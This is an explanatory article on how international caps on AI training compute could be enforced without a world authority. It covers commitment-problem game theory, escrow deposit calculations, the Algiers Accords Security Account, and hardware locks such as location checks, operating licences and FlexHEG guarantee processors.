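# Automated enforcement of agreements through escrow, hardware locks and programmed sanctions

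## What is an agreement that enforces itself?

A self-enforcing agreement is one that the parties keep without an outside authority to compel them. They keep it because they would lose more than they would gain by breaking it, or because a mechanism prevents or punishes the breach. Ordinary contracts seldom need this property, since courts can enforce them with the help of the police. But no court can force sovereign states to keep their agreements. Automated enforcement would use a mechanism in place of the missing court: a deposit that the violator loses, a chip that stops working when someone breaks a rule, or a program that imposes a penalty without a further decision by anyone.

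Two rival states, A and B, might agree to cap the computing power (compute) used to train AI systems. Training the most advanced systems takes very large numbers of specialised chips. *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) compares compute to the uranium in nuclear treaties, because officials can trace it, measure it and watch the few firms that supply it. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), an agreement can state such a cap as a total number of arithmetic operations or as the speed at which a group of chips performs them.

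Neither state can take the other to a court it must obey. Both would be safer if both held back, but either would be in danger if it held back alone. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) compares the position of AI companies and countries to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players would both gain by cooperating, yet each does better by defecting. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It asks the US government to support international work on the technical and governance tools for pacing AI development, but it does not ask any company to slow down now (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

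### The commitment problem

A and B may both want the cap and still fail to get it, because neither can credibly promise to keep it once circumstances change. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. The standard account is in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995), which examines why rational states ever fight. War destroys things both sides value, so some peaceful division of the stakes should leave both better off. One of Fearon's explanations is that a state may have a reason to renege on that division later, and its rival can foresee this. The bargain can therefore fail even when both states are rational and well informed.

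Fearon illustrates the point with two gunslingers. Each would most like to kill the other by stealth but prefers peace to an open gunfight. A sheriff could enforce the peace, but without one, neither can credibly promise not to shoot the other in the back. Repeated dealings often solve such problems because a party that cheats can expect retaliation later, but here the victim would be dead and unable to retaliate.

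The same argument can be written in algebra. Suppose two states, A and B, are dividing something worth 1, and A's share is x. Let f be A's chance of winning a war if A strikes first, s be A's chance if B strikes first, and a and b be the costs of war to A and B. A has no reason to attack while x is greater than f − a, and B has none while x is less than s + b. If f is 0.55, s is 0.45 and war costs each side 0.1, any share for A between 0.45 and 0.55 keeps the peace without an outside enforcer. If f is 0.7 and s is 0.3, with the same costs, A needs more than 0.6 to stay peaceful but B will stay peaceful only if A gets less than 0.4, so no division satisfies both.

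Fearon doubted that first-strike advantages have often been large enough to rule out every bargain, even in July 1914. He thought preventive war was more common. A state that is growing stronger cannot bind itself not to use its strength later, so a rival in relative decline may prefer to fight before it weakens further.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, traced both cases to one mechanism, a large and rapid shift in power. To keep its rival from fighting during such a shift, the rising side must promise benefits that it will soon be strong enough to withhold. Let V be the value of everything the two have to divide, now and later. Let M_A and M_B be what each could secure by fighting today, M_A′ what A could secure by fighting one period later, and δ the weight that the states give to the next period. Bargaining breaks down when

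δM_A′ − M_A > V − (M_A + M_B)

The left side measures A's growth in power, and the right side is what the two parties would save by not fighting. In the preventive-war case, if the states are very patient, the condition reduces to Δ(1 − d) > d, where Δ is the rise in A's chance of winning and d is the fraction of the stakes that war destroys. If war would destroy a tenth of the stakes, a rise of a little over 11 percentage points is enough to make the bargain fail.

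How badly this affects a cap on AI training depends on what A would gain by breaking it. If a secret training run gave A a modest commercial edge, B could discover it later, retaliate and negotiate again. But if the run gave A a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that A could impose its preferred outcome on all rivals and keep doing so, then B, like the dead gunslinger, could not retaliate. The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's argument here and finds a significant risk of pre-emptive war in the period before one state develops superintelligent AI.

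Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) illustrates how much two sides could lose by failing to agree. Suppose the winner of the race gets 10,000 units of resources and the loser gets 1, the odds are even, and each side values every tenfold increase equally. The gamble is then worth as much to each side as a guaranteed 100 units, whereas an equal split would give each 5,000. Both should want the split, but a side that becomes confident of winning has a strong reason to abandon the deal. Sanctions and a damaged reputation would do little to deter a state that expects to dominate everyone who might punish it.

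### Would it take a single world authority?

If agreements fail because no authority can enforce them, one remedy is to create an authority over the whole world. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "singleton" for such an order. *What is a Singleton?* (2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the main features of its domain. A democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a sufficiently powerful machine could be a singleton. Bostrom lists dangerous arms races among the problems that may have no solution while many independent powers share the highest level.

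That leads easily to the stronger conclusion that only a singleton could hold A and B to their cap. Sovereigns keep a promise to each other only as long as it benefits them. An enforcer weaker than the parties cannot compel them, and one stronger than both is already close to being a singleton.

This argument's first premise is weak, because keeping a promise can remain in a party's interest. Fearon insists that the absence of a higher authority does not by itself explain war, and the algebra above supports him. Bargains hold without such an authority when the first-strike advantage is small and the losses from fighting are substantial. Anything that reduces the gain from cheating, or increases the loss from it, could therefore enforce a single agreement without having to levy taxes or settle borders. There is also good reason to prefer this narrower kind of enforcement to a singleton. Bostrom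 notes that a singleton that goes bad takes the whole civilisation with it, and no healthier rival remains to overtake it.

The boundary between a self-enforcing agreement and a singleton is not always clear. Bostrom allows that a self-enforcing moral code would amount to a singleton if everyone adopted it and it prescribed enough. Forethought discusses an impartial military that the United States and China might build together and place under AI systems bound to enforce their deal. Such a military might meet Bostrom's definition, though a mechanism that governed only large training runs would fall well short of it.

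### Self-enforcement by incentive and by device

In economics, "self-enforcing" has a strict meaning. *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements* (Telser, 1980) describes a relationship that each party is free to end at any time. A party ends it if and only if the immediate gain from stopping exceeds the expected present value of continuing. Suppose the cap is worth 5 units a year to A, who discounts the future at 10% a year. Continuing is then worth 50 units today, so A will keep the cap if cheating would bring a one-time gain of 30 and break it if cheating would bring 60.

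No outsider takes part in enforcement. Telser wrote in a 1987 chapter, also titled *A theory of self-enforcing agreements*, that the parties judge for themselves whether a violation has occurred, and that the injured party's only recourse is to end the agreement. Nobody assesses damages or decides whether the violation was wilful or accidental. B can therefore answer even a small or mistaken breach only by giving up the whole cap.

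Incentives alone might still help hold an agreement together. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, model a race between two blocs in which an uncontrolled contest risks a catastrophe for both. They calculate that if each bloc values winning about one and a half times as much as the existing balance of power, and defecting first gives it at most a 75% chance of winning, a perceived 10% chance of catastrophe could be enough to keep both in the agreement. The model is deliberately simple and its result depends on those inputs, so a government that thought victory nearly certain, or the danger exaggerated, could decide to defect.

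Agreements that rely on locked chips or automatic penalties enforce themselves in a different sense, because a device prevents or punishes a breach regardless of what the parties want at that moment. This is hardly self-enforcement by Telser's definition, since something other than the parties' own choices intervenes. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes its proposed chip mechanism as a trusted third party.

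Incentives still matter when a device enforces an agreement, because A and B must agree to install the device and keep maintaining it. Aarne and Petrie point out that a state with its own chip industry could leave such an arrangement by going back to making chips without the mechanism. This would take time, and the other side would have a chance to react. A good device therefore makes a breach slower and harder to hide.

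*Self-Enforcing International Agreements and the Limits of Coercion*, by the legal scholar Paul Stephan, observes that treaty makers can choose between self-enforcement and coercion by third parties, and cites some evidence that coercive sanctions crowd out self-enforcement. That evidence comes from studies of individuals making contracts, so it is only a hint about how governments behave.

### Escrow, hardware locks and programmed penalties

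In an escrow arrangement, a third party, the custodian, holds something of value and either returns it or declares it forfeit under conditions set in advance. A and B might each place gold with a bank in a neutral country, agreeing that B receives A's gold if A trains a system above the cap. In Telser's calculation, the deposit adds to what A loses by cheating, so it has to be large enough to outweigh the gain. Forethought points out, in discussing private deals, that escrow cannot hold wealth the parties do not yet have, which includes much of what people expect to gain from advanced AI.

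A hardware lock is a mechanism, built into or attached to a device, that stops the device from working, or from doing certain work, unless certain conditions are met. One version requires an operating licence, a digitally signed permission that expires after a limited time or amount of use. Another checks each computation against a ruleset, a set of machine-readable rules. The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, is a proposed design that would place a tamper-protected processor alongside the AI chip to do this checking. Such a lock would prevent A from completing the forbidden training run on its locked chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) judges hardware-level controls technically feasible in principle but "unevenly mature in practice".

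A programmed penalty takes effect once a stated condition is recorded as met, with no further decision needed. It is usually written into a smart contract, a program that holds assets and moves them when coded conditions are met. Smart contracts generally run on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly. They depend on an oracle, the person, sensor or procedure that supplies them with facts about the outside world. The penalty need not be money. Forethought considers a drastic form in which each state installs AI systems that can damage that state if it breaks the deal.

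The families overlap, and a smart contract can serve as the custodian of a deposit. All of them also need the same chain of five parts: a rule, a way to observe conduct, a decision that the rule was broken, a means of acting, and someone who holds the asset or the key. For the cap between A and B, the chain might look like this:

| Part of the chain | Escrow | Hardware lock | Programmed penalty |
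|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | A written limit on training compute | The limit as part of a ruleset | The limit as a coded condition |
| Observation | Inspectors and records of chip use | A processor that monitors the chip's work | An oracle's report |
| Decision | An arbitrator's finding | An automatic comparison with the ruleset | An automatic comparison with the condition |
| Action | The custodian pays A's deposit to B | The chip stops the computation | The program moves assets or ends access |
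| Holder | The custodian | Whoever can sign licences or new rules | Whoever controls the program and its assets |

Automation usually covers only part of a column, and a failure in one part can make the rest useless. Even the largest deposit does not deter A from cheating if B cannot detect it. Cheating is harder to observe here than in nuclear arms control because, as Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse note, computations leave no physical traces. Inspectors can measure how far a state has enriched its uranium, but they cannot examine a chip to see what it computed last month. A lock avoids this problem by monitoring computations as they happen, but only on the chips that carry it. Finding the other chips is a separate task. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a survey in which the research group Epoch AI used public sources and satellite images to identify the facilities housing 15% of the world's 20.2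 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI looked only for large sites, so a determined intelligence service would find more, but a violator would choose the small ones.

### Verification and enforcement

Verification means showing what happened, and enforcement means imposing a consequence for it. For example, a meter can verify how much computation a data centre has performed, and a switch can enforce a cap by cutting the power when the reading exceeds it. The two are easy to confuse because one device can do both.

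Aarne and Petrie compare verification-based and ruleset-based agreements. In a verification-based agreement, parties A and B fit their chips with a mechanism that can prove what the chips have run, but nothing in the hardware blocks a breach. If A fails to show that it has complied, B retaliates by other means, probably by ceasing to comply as well. In a ruleset-based agreement, the chips block forbidden work automatically, and their rules change only when all the participants, or a large fraction of them, sign the update, so A cannot abandon the agreed limit overnight.

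Aarne and Petrie describe a case in which the ruleset, though it looks stronger, is more dangerous than verification alone. Suppose A secretly finds a way to defeat the lock on a very large number of its own chips. Under verification alone, B can drop the cap as soon as it finds out. Under the ruleset, B's chips stay locked until B also finds a way around the mechanism, and A can refuse to sign any change that would release them. A's head start could therefore be longer than if there had been no lock.

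The case for rulesets is stronger again if even a short breach could do catastrophic damage or win a decisive strategic advantage. B's freedom to respond is then worth little, because the response would come too late. Similarly, Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse want AI agreements to prevent violations, not merely deter them, because a large enough harm would make any later penalty pointless.

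## How does escrow hold a party to its word, and how large must the deposit be?

Suppose A is tempted by a secret training run that would earn it $10 billion, rather than by a decisive lead, which no later penalty could undo.

To guard against that run, A and B each deposit gold with a neutral custodian under signed instructions for when to return it. The custodian might, for instance, return the gold at the end of any year in which inspectors certify that the depositor stayed under the cap. The instructions also name the person or body whose finding of a breach the custodian must accept. If that person or body finds A in breach, the custodian gives A's gold to the recipient named in the instructions. Otherwise A takes the gold back or leaves it in place to cover the next year. The custodian must follow these terms even when a powerful depositor wants them changed.

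Paying the forfeited gold to B would compensate it for the harm, but B would then also profit from a false accusation and have a reason to slant its evidence or pressure the arbitrator. A and B could remove that reason by sending the gold to a third party, such as a disaster relief fund, but B would then get nothing for its losses. A compromise is to pay B only the losses it can prove and give the rest to the fund.

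### The smallest deposit that deters cheating

Let D be the deposit and g the gain from cheating. Let p be the probability that A loses the deposit if it cheats, which requires the inspectors to find the run, the arbitrator to rule against A and the custodian to act on the ruling. Let e be the probability that A loses the deposit even if it keeps to the cap.

A can expect g − pD if it cheats and −eD if it is honest. Honesty is the better choice when −eD is greater than g − pD. Adding pD to both sides gives (p − e)D > g, and so, as long as p is greater than e,

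D > g/(p − e)

With g at $10 billion, p at 0.5 and e at 0.05, the deposit must exceed 10/0.45, or $22.2 billion. If the inspectors are much worse and p is only 0.1, the deposit must exceed 10/0.05, or $200 billion.

A deposit also costs an honest party money. The party could lose the deposit by mistake, which costs it eD on average, and it cannot use the money for anything else. If tied-up capital costs 4% a year, a deposit of $22.2 billion costs an honest A about $2 billion a year, made up of $1.1 billion in expected mistaken losses and $0.9 billion in capital costs. The table repeats the calculation for other values of p and e, keeping the gain from cheating at $10 billion.

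| Chance that a cheat loses the deposit (p) | Chance that an honest party loses it (e) | Minimum deposit | Yearly cost to an honest party |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.05 | $11.8 billion | $1.1 billion |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | $22.2 billion | $2.0 billion |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | $20.4 billion | $1.0 billion |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | $200 billion | $18 billion |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | $111 billion | $5.6 billion |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | No deposit is enough | – |

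If the cap is worth $5 billion a year to A, an honest A will join when the deposit is $22.2 billion but stay out when it is $200 billion. A larger deposit deters cheating but can also keep honest parties out. Better detection doesn't have this drawback, because raising p from 0.5 to 0.9 lets the parties cut the deposit almost in half, which also makes membership cheaper for honest parties. Reducing false alarms, by cutting e from 5% to 1% when p is 0.5, barely changes the size of the deposit but halves its yearly cost. If the inspectors are no more likely to punish a cheat than an honest party, the size of the deposit has no effect on whether a party cheats.

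A could avoid most of the capital cost by depositing government bonds instead of gold, if the custodian passed on the interest. The expected loss from mistakes would remain.

B can know least about g, because it depends on what A's leaders want. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examine how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They conclude that a pledge backed by a future loss reassures a rival only if the loss exceeds the gain that even a highly aggressive government would expect from breaking the pledge. Otherwise such a government could pretend to be restrained, wait until it was strong, and then renege. They add that intentions can change when a government's personnel change. B would therefore have to set the deposit for the most aggressive government A might plausibly have. If that government would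 value the secret run at $40 billion, the minimum deposit at p = 0.5 and e = 0.05 rises to $89 billion, which costs an honest A about $8 billion a year. That is more than the cap is worth to A in this example, so B's suspicion alone would keep an honest A out of the agreement.

### Hostages and bonds

Another weakness of gold as a deposit is that B wants it as much as A does. Writers on strategy and economics have examined this problem through the older practice of giving hostages.

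Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, imagines a kidnapper who has lost his nerve and wants to let his victim go, but fears that the victim will then identify him. The victim would gladly promise silence, but would have no reason to keep the promise once free. Schelling suggests that the victim confess to something he badly wants to keep secret or, if he has no such secret, create one by doing something compromising in front of the kidnapper. The secret then serves as a hostage. Exposing it would ruin the victim but gain the kidnapper very little, so the kidnapper has no reason to reveal it as long as the victim keeps quiet.

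In *Credible Commitments* (1983), the economist Oliver Williamson applied the idea to trade between companies. He gives the example of a king who loves two daughters equally and must send one as a hostage. The king should send the plainer one, because the holder will be less tempted to keep her. In the formula's terms, the deposit's value to A determines how strongly it deters A, while its value to B affects how hard B will try to have A found guilty. An asset worth $22 billion to A and almost nothing to B would deter A as well as gold does, with less risk of a contrived forfeiture, but it would leave B with almost no compensation if A did cheat. If everyone wants the only assets on offer, a neutral custodian can reduce the risk of a contrived forfeiture by keeping them out of B's hands.

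A hostage can also provide too little security. The economist David Friedman, in *The Hostage Problem*, tells how King Stephen of England made an agreement with John Marshal and took John's son William as security. While Stephen was away with his army, John brought in supplies and hired troops. Stephen returned, demanded surrender and threatened to kill the boy. John replied that he still had William's brother, and the hammer and anvil with which to forge more sons. Friedman concludes that Stephen had overestimated how much John valued William. Stephen was then unwilling to kill William, so p was low as well. Automatic forfeiture would solve the problem of Stephen's unwillingness, since no one would have to carry out the threat, but it would not make the hostage worth more to John.

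### Deposits in treaties with many members

An agreement among many states faces another difficulty, because a state can benefit from the others' restraint without joining. Gerber and Wichardt (2009), in *Providing public goods in the absence of strong institutions*, propose a two-stage mechanism. Every player first decides whether to pay a deposit. If all pay, they go on to the second stage, in which each player gets the deposit back only if they contribute the agreed share. If any player refuses to pay, those who paid get a refund and there is no agreement.

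Suppose four states have 10 units of money each, and every unit that any of them spends on safety is worth 0.4 to each of the four. Each state ends up with 16 if all four spend everything, and keeps its 10 if none spends anything. But a state that spends nothing while the other three spend everything ends up with 22. The gain from cheating is therefore 6, so any deposit above 6 makes cheating unprofitable if detection is certain and mistakes never happen. A state also can't benefit from the others' spending by refusing to pay the deposit, because under the refund rule its refusal cancels the agreement and leaves it with 10 instead of 16.

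Researchers have taken such deposits furthest as a practical proposal in climate policy. The Kyoto Protocol's Enforcement Branch could penalize countries that missed their obligations, and *Enforcing the Kyoto Protocol* (2007) examines whether these penalties would bring a country back into compliance. A country that has already broken one obligation may well ignore the penalty too. The political scientist Jon Hovi and co-authors (2012) proposed that countries pay deposits when they ratify a climate treaty and recover them by meeting their emissions targets. The treaty body would then not have to collect money from a country that had just shown it was unwilling to comply.

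Cherry and McEvoy (2013), in *Enforcing Compliance with Environmental Agreements in the Absence of Strong Institutions*, tested the idea in the laboratory. Their subjects chose whether to join an agreement and pay a deposit before they decided what to contribute to a common good. If enough joined, the agreement took effect, and members who then contributed as agreed got their deposits back. If too few joined, the experimenters returned the deposits at once and the subjects played an ordinary game of voluntary contributions. The groups achieved nearly all the available gains when the agreement required everyone to join, but the deposits were far less effective, and in some cases disruptive, when it required only some to join.

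The example of the four states suggests a reason. If three members are enough, each ends up with 12, which is still better than 10, but the state that stays out gets 22. Every state would therefore prefer to be the one outside, and the deposit gives none of them a reason to join.

Other experiments had similar results. In *When Does Informal Enforcement Work?*, subjects could free-ride by staying out of an agreement or by joining and breaking it. Punishing members who broke it improved compliance only when there was also enforcement against staying out. McEvoy (2008) found that groups provided less of the common good when members could break their commitments and had to finance the enforcement themselves, but provided significantly more when the agreement required everyone to join. The finding about financing is relevant to AI agreements because someone has to pay the inspectors.

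A rule that everyone must join has no drawback for a cap between A and B alone, since neither would hold back without the other. When other states can also train advanced systems, the rule lets any one of them block the agreement, but without it each has a reason to stay out. Governments would also probably get worse results than the laboratory experiments did. The experimenters knew what each subject had contributed, so p was close to 1 and e close to 0, whereas inspectors looking for secret training runs would be much less sure.

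### The Security Account of the Algiers Accords

Iran and the United States have operated a large escrow. It came out of the crisis that began in 1979, when Iran detained American nationals and the United States froze Iranian assets. Algeria acted as intermediary, and its government issued the settlement, known as the Algiers Accords, as a set of declarations. The *Declaration of the Government of the Democratic and Popular Republic of Algeria* (1981) describes the task as resolving the crisis over 52 detained Americans on the basis of commitments from both governments.

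One of those commitments required the United States to end the lawsuits against Iran in American courts and release the Iranian property those courts had attached. Americans with claims against Iran would instead take them to a new arbitral tribunal in The Hague. But once Iran had its property back, it might refuse to pay the claimants what the tribunal awarded.

The two governments dealt with this by holding some of the money back. In August 1981 the United States transferred $2.038 billion of Iranian assets to a Dutch depositary, the N.V. Settlement Bank, according to the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal's *Decision No. DEC 130-A28-FT* (2000). The bank put $1 billion into a Security Account and sent the rest to Iran. Algeria's central bank served as escrow agent. The two sides chose the Dutch central bank as "mutually agreeable" to manage the depositary, according to an agreement set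 out by the U.S. Embassy in The Hague (1981). Whenever the Security Account fell below $500 million, Iran had to promptly top it up to that level. This duty would last until the Tribunal's president certified that Iran had satisfied every award against it, and Iran would then get back whatever remained.

The account was security for debts and not a fine for misconduct, so the release condition was simple. When the arbitrators made an award to an American claimant, the money came out of the account without a new decision in Tehran. President Bush (2001) told Congress in *President's Periodic Report on the National Emergency* that successful American claimants had received $2.516 billion from the account by March 2001.

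That was two and a half times the opening balance, so the account depended on refills. Most of the money for them came from interest on the account. Early on, the United States had wanted this interest added to the account, while Iran had wanted it for itself. In 1982 the Tribunal ruled that it should go into a separate account at the same bank, from which Iran could draw to meet its refill duty. President Clinton reported in *Message to the Congress Reporting on the National Emergency* (1994) that Iran had moved $874 million from there into the Security Account. Iran then used the proceeds of oil sales to the United States, which the US Treasury licensed case by case. Both sources were partly outside Iran's control, which may help to explain why the arrangement lasted as long as it did.

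Clinton reported that the balance had fallen below the $500 million minimum almost 50 times. A year earlier, Clinton (1993) had reported 36 times. The balance stayed below the minimum throughout the year between the reports, so the two figures were probably counted in different ways. By either count, Iran had topped up the account dozens of times before it stopped doing so.

Iran made its last deposit from oil sales on 8 October 1992. On 5 November, after some large awards, the balance dropped to $254 million, and the bank notified the parties the same day. Iran did not restore the balance. The United States brought a case in September 1993 and waited more than seven years for a decision. In the meantime, Clinton reported one credit of $15 million, in February 1996, which according to the Tribunal came from money the United States had agreed to pay Iran in a settlement.

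Iran argued before the Tribunal that it did not need to pay in more, because only two private claims against it remained, for at most $62 million before interest, and the account held enough to cover them. The account existed to pay awards, and Iran said the bank had paid every one fully and immediately. Iran also pointed to lower oil prices and its long war with Iraq, and complained that the United States had posted no security of its own. The United States answered that the text set a figure of $500 million, and that the parties had chosen a fixed figure so that nobody would have to guess in advance what the pending claims were worth. It also had a counterclaim pending, which in its view took the total above $500 million.

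The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal agreed with the United States' reading of the text. The parties could have written in a guarantee that shrank as fewer claims remained, but they did not. The arbitrators also could not tell whether the balance was sufficient without first deciding all the remaining claims. The war with Iraq was already under way when Iran signed. In December 2000 the Tribunal therefore held that Iran had been in breach since late 1992.

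The Tribunal then declined to order Iran to pay, saying that it "cannot assume that Iran will remain in non-compliance in the future". Mosk (2000), one of the arbitrators, wrote in *Concurring Opinion of Richard M. Mosk* that a statement of the Tribunal's expectation "should be sufficient". The United States had also asked to pay any future awards it owed Iran into the Security Account until the balance was back at $500 million. This would have given the duty to refill the account some force, but the Tribunal refused.

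Contrary to that expectation, Iran had added nothing to the deposit by the time of the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal's *Decision No. DEC 132-A33-FT* (2004), in which the arbitrators went further and "requested" Iran to comply. They refused to make Iran's own claims wait until it complied, and acknowledged that they had no power to enforce their decisions. Iran pointed out that by then no private American claimant was still waiting for payment.

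The money already in the bank worked as security, but Iran eventually broke its promise to add more. It forfeited nothing by doing so, which left the refill duty with the same commitment problem as any other promise between sovereigns. Iran also had a fair point that a fixed minimum of $500 million made less sense as the claims dwindled. A and B could avoid both problems by paying in the full amount at the start and agreeing on a schedule for reducing it. The first payment would be harder for them than it was for Iran, however, because Iran's opening $1 billion came out of assets that the United States had already frozen, whereas A and B would have to send abroad wealth that they still controlled.

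Iran's own claims against the United States had no security account behind them, and Iran has continued to complain about this since the private claims ended. The United States paid Iran $400 million in 2016 in partial settlement of one claim, according to Mondaq. In early 2026 the Tribunal had still not decided the largest of Iran's remaining claims.

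## How can a chip be made to stop when a rule is broken?

Losing a deposit punishes A only after inspectors have found the secret training run, whereas a hardware lock would stop the run before it finished. The proposed locks differ mainly in how much information they need about what the chip is doing. A location check establishes only where the chip is, and an operating licence controls whether it may run at all. FlexHEG, the most ambitious design, would monitor the computation itself.

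### Location checks

The most promising way to check a chip's location is to time a signal. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes how this works with "landmark servers" at known places. A server sends a signal to the chip, the chip returns its authenticated identity, and the server measures the delay. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 750 kilometres away. If the server is in Malaysia, the chip can't be in China. The chip's owner can make it seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem nearer than it is unless someone has copied its identity. Satellite positioning works less well because its signals are easy to fake and too weak to get through the walls of a data centre.

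Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compared signal timing with other ways of locating a chip. In Tavenner (2026), *Should We Track AI Chips?*, one of them, Jacob Feldgoise, explains that they looked for methods that were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only signal timing and physical inspection met all four criteria. The other methods, including video inspections, mail-in inspections and inventory software, all fell short on security. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, physical inspection never found more diverted chips per dollar than signal timing. The researchers still recommend inspections as a supplement, especially for following up a suspicious result. According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), CSET estimates that location checks are accurate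 to about 20 miles at best, which is usually enough to identify the country but not the building.

A location check becomes a lock if failing it shuts down the chip. Aarne and Petrie describe a region lock, in which a chip stops working unless it can verify that it is close enough to an authorised landmark server. Whoever runs the servers can then decide where chips work, but can't single out one user's chips from others in the same place.

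Region locks suit export controls better than they suit the cap between A and B. If A broke the cap, it would probably do so in its own data centres, where the chips are allowed to be, so a region lock would not stop them.

### Operating licences

An operating licence works much like credit on a prepaid electricity meter, in that the chip stops when it runs out. In a typical design, the manufacturer stores a secret number, called a private key, in a part of the chip that the owner can't read. The licence issuer keeps the matching public key in a register. The chip can sign a message with its private key, and anyone with the public key can check the signature, so the pair identifies the chip. The chip also carries the issuer's own public key, which it uses to check that a licence is genuine.

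To renew a licence, the operator sends the issuer a request signed by the chip. The issuer finds the chip in the register and, if it decides the chip qualifies, signs a short message that names the chip and states how long or how much it may run. The chip checks that the signature is valid, that the licence is meant for it, and that it hasn't accepted the same licence before. It then loads the new allowance, which a clock or counter runs down. When the allowance reaches zero, the chip locks and accepts only a new licence.

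A chip's licence can expire after a set number of operations, tracked by a counter, or after a set time, tracked by a clock. If a chip performs 10^15 operations a second at full speed, a licence for 2.6 × 10^21 operations lasts about 30 days of continuous work, and longer if the chip is sometimes idle. A 30-day licence expires after 30 days however much the chip is used. An owner who could set the clock back could extend a time-based licence indefinitely, so *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) includes accurate timekeeping among the requirements for its design.

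The length of the licence determines how much computing A could still do after the issuer stopped renewing it. Suppose the cap is 10^26 operations for any one training run, and A has 100,000 of these chips, which in practice run at 40% of full speed. Together they perform about 3.5 × 10^24 operations a day and would reach the cap in 29 days. If A had just renewed 30-day licences, it could pass the cap before its chips locked. With 7-day licences, it would get only about a quarter of the way. However, with 7-day licences, a fault that kept the issuer offline for a week would also stop every honest data centre.

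The licence does not record what the chip has been doing, so Petrie and Aarne suggest that the issuer sign a new licence only after auditors have received evidence that recent use was within the rules. Licences could also help with chips that go missing. Aarne and Petrie note that a government could claim to have lost chips that it was secretly using. If the issuer verifiably refused to license those chips, other states would have less reason to worry about whether the loss was genuine.

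Aarne and Petrie also consider giving each bloc of states the power to disable much of the other's AI computing power by withholding licences. They don't expect either bloc to use this veto regularly. It would be meant to give the side that is behind some leverage to make the leader slow down or share its technology.

### Limits on clusters and approval of individual runs

The type of licence just described stops all of a chip's work, harmless or not. A limit on cluster size is narrower and relies on the need for thousands of chips to exchange data continually when training an advanced model. Each chip would exchange data at high speed only with a limited group of other chips, whose identities it could check. In the example above, A's 100,000 chips would reach the cap in 29 days, while a cluster of 1,000 would need almost eight years.

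*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* lists a maximum cluster size as a possible minimal rule for small-scale uses. A university or hospital could work freely within the limit without having to describe its work to anyone. The rule would also have to cover traffic between clusters, since a developer might otherwise join several permitted clusters over an ordinary network and accept some loss of speed. It would restrict training much more than use, because many small clusters can each run a copy of a trained model.

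The next step up is to approve large computations one at a time. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests requiring a current licence only for computations with certain technical properties, such as exceeding a compute threshold. For the largest training runs, the chips could require signatures from several states. A might declare the program it wanted to run and the number of operations needed. If B agreed, it would sign a digital fingerprint of that program, and A's chips would run only a program that matched the fingerprint.

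Approving each training run separately would let A and B treat a medical model differently from a military one of the same size. Aarne and Petrie discuss a version that covers only new types of training run that advance the state of the art, and warn that it would be hard to implement. One difficulty is that A would not want to show B the details of its best models. Another is that B's signature gives little assurance unless something on A's side checks that the program does only what A declared.

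### FlexHEG

FlexHEG is meant to deal with both difficulties. It would put each AI chip, or a small group of chips, in a sealed enclosure with its memory and a second chip, the guarantee processor. Everything entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through the guarantee processor, which could also read part of the AI chip's internal state. The guarantee processor could block any work the ruleset forbade.

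The guarantee processor can also sign statements about what it has measured, and encrypt them so only the intended recipient can read them. Suppose A trains a model on 10,000 chips. Each guarantee processor counts the operations on its own chip, and the processors share these counts over authenticated connections and add them up. B then receives a signed statement that training the model took fewer than 10^26 operations. B doesn't learn the exact number or anything about the model's design. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests that similar statements could cover the training methods used and a model's score on a standard test.

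How strong the enclosure has to be depends on what A is promising. If A only wants to prove what its chips have done, Petrie and Aarne think the enclosure just needs to ensure that tampering with large numbers of devices would leave evidence. A promise about future use requires a stronger one, because a government that had decided to break the agreement openly wouldn't care about leaving evidence. The enclosure must then respond to tampering by permanently disabling the AI chip, for instance by blowing microscopic fuses. The disabling mechanism would be separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely. Aarne and Petrie doubt that any enclosure could be trusted without supervision, so they expect some inspections to continue even with the strongest version.

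The guarantee processor would also need regular updates, perhaps every three months, and would block the AI chip if an update didn't arrive. An update could fix a security flaw or, with the right signatures, change the rules.

Neither A nor B would willingly fill its data centres with locks that the other had designed in secret. All the FlexHEG reports therefore recommend an open design that outsiders can audit. For rivals who still don't trust it, Aarne and Petrie propose fitting two guarantee processors, one made by each bloc, and locking the device if their outputs differ. A hidden weakness in one would then be useless without a matching weakness in the other. The enclosure could likewise consist of several nested shells, some made by each bloc. Aarne and Petrie think this duplication might raise the added cost from, say, 5% of the hardware price to 10%. Petrie and Aarne guess that AI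 developers would accept an extra 1–2% in normal circumstances, 5% if regulations required it, and 20% only with strong support from the top.

### Why harmful use is hard to detect

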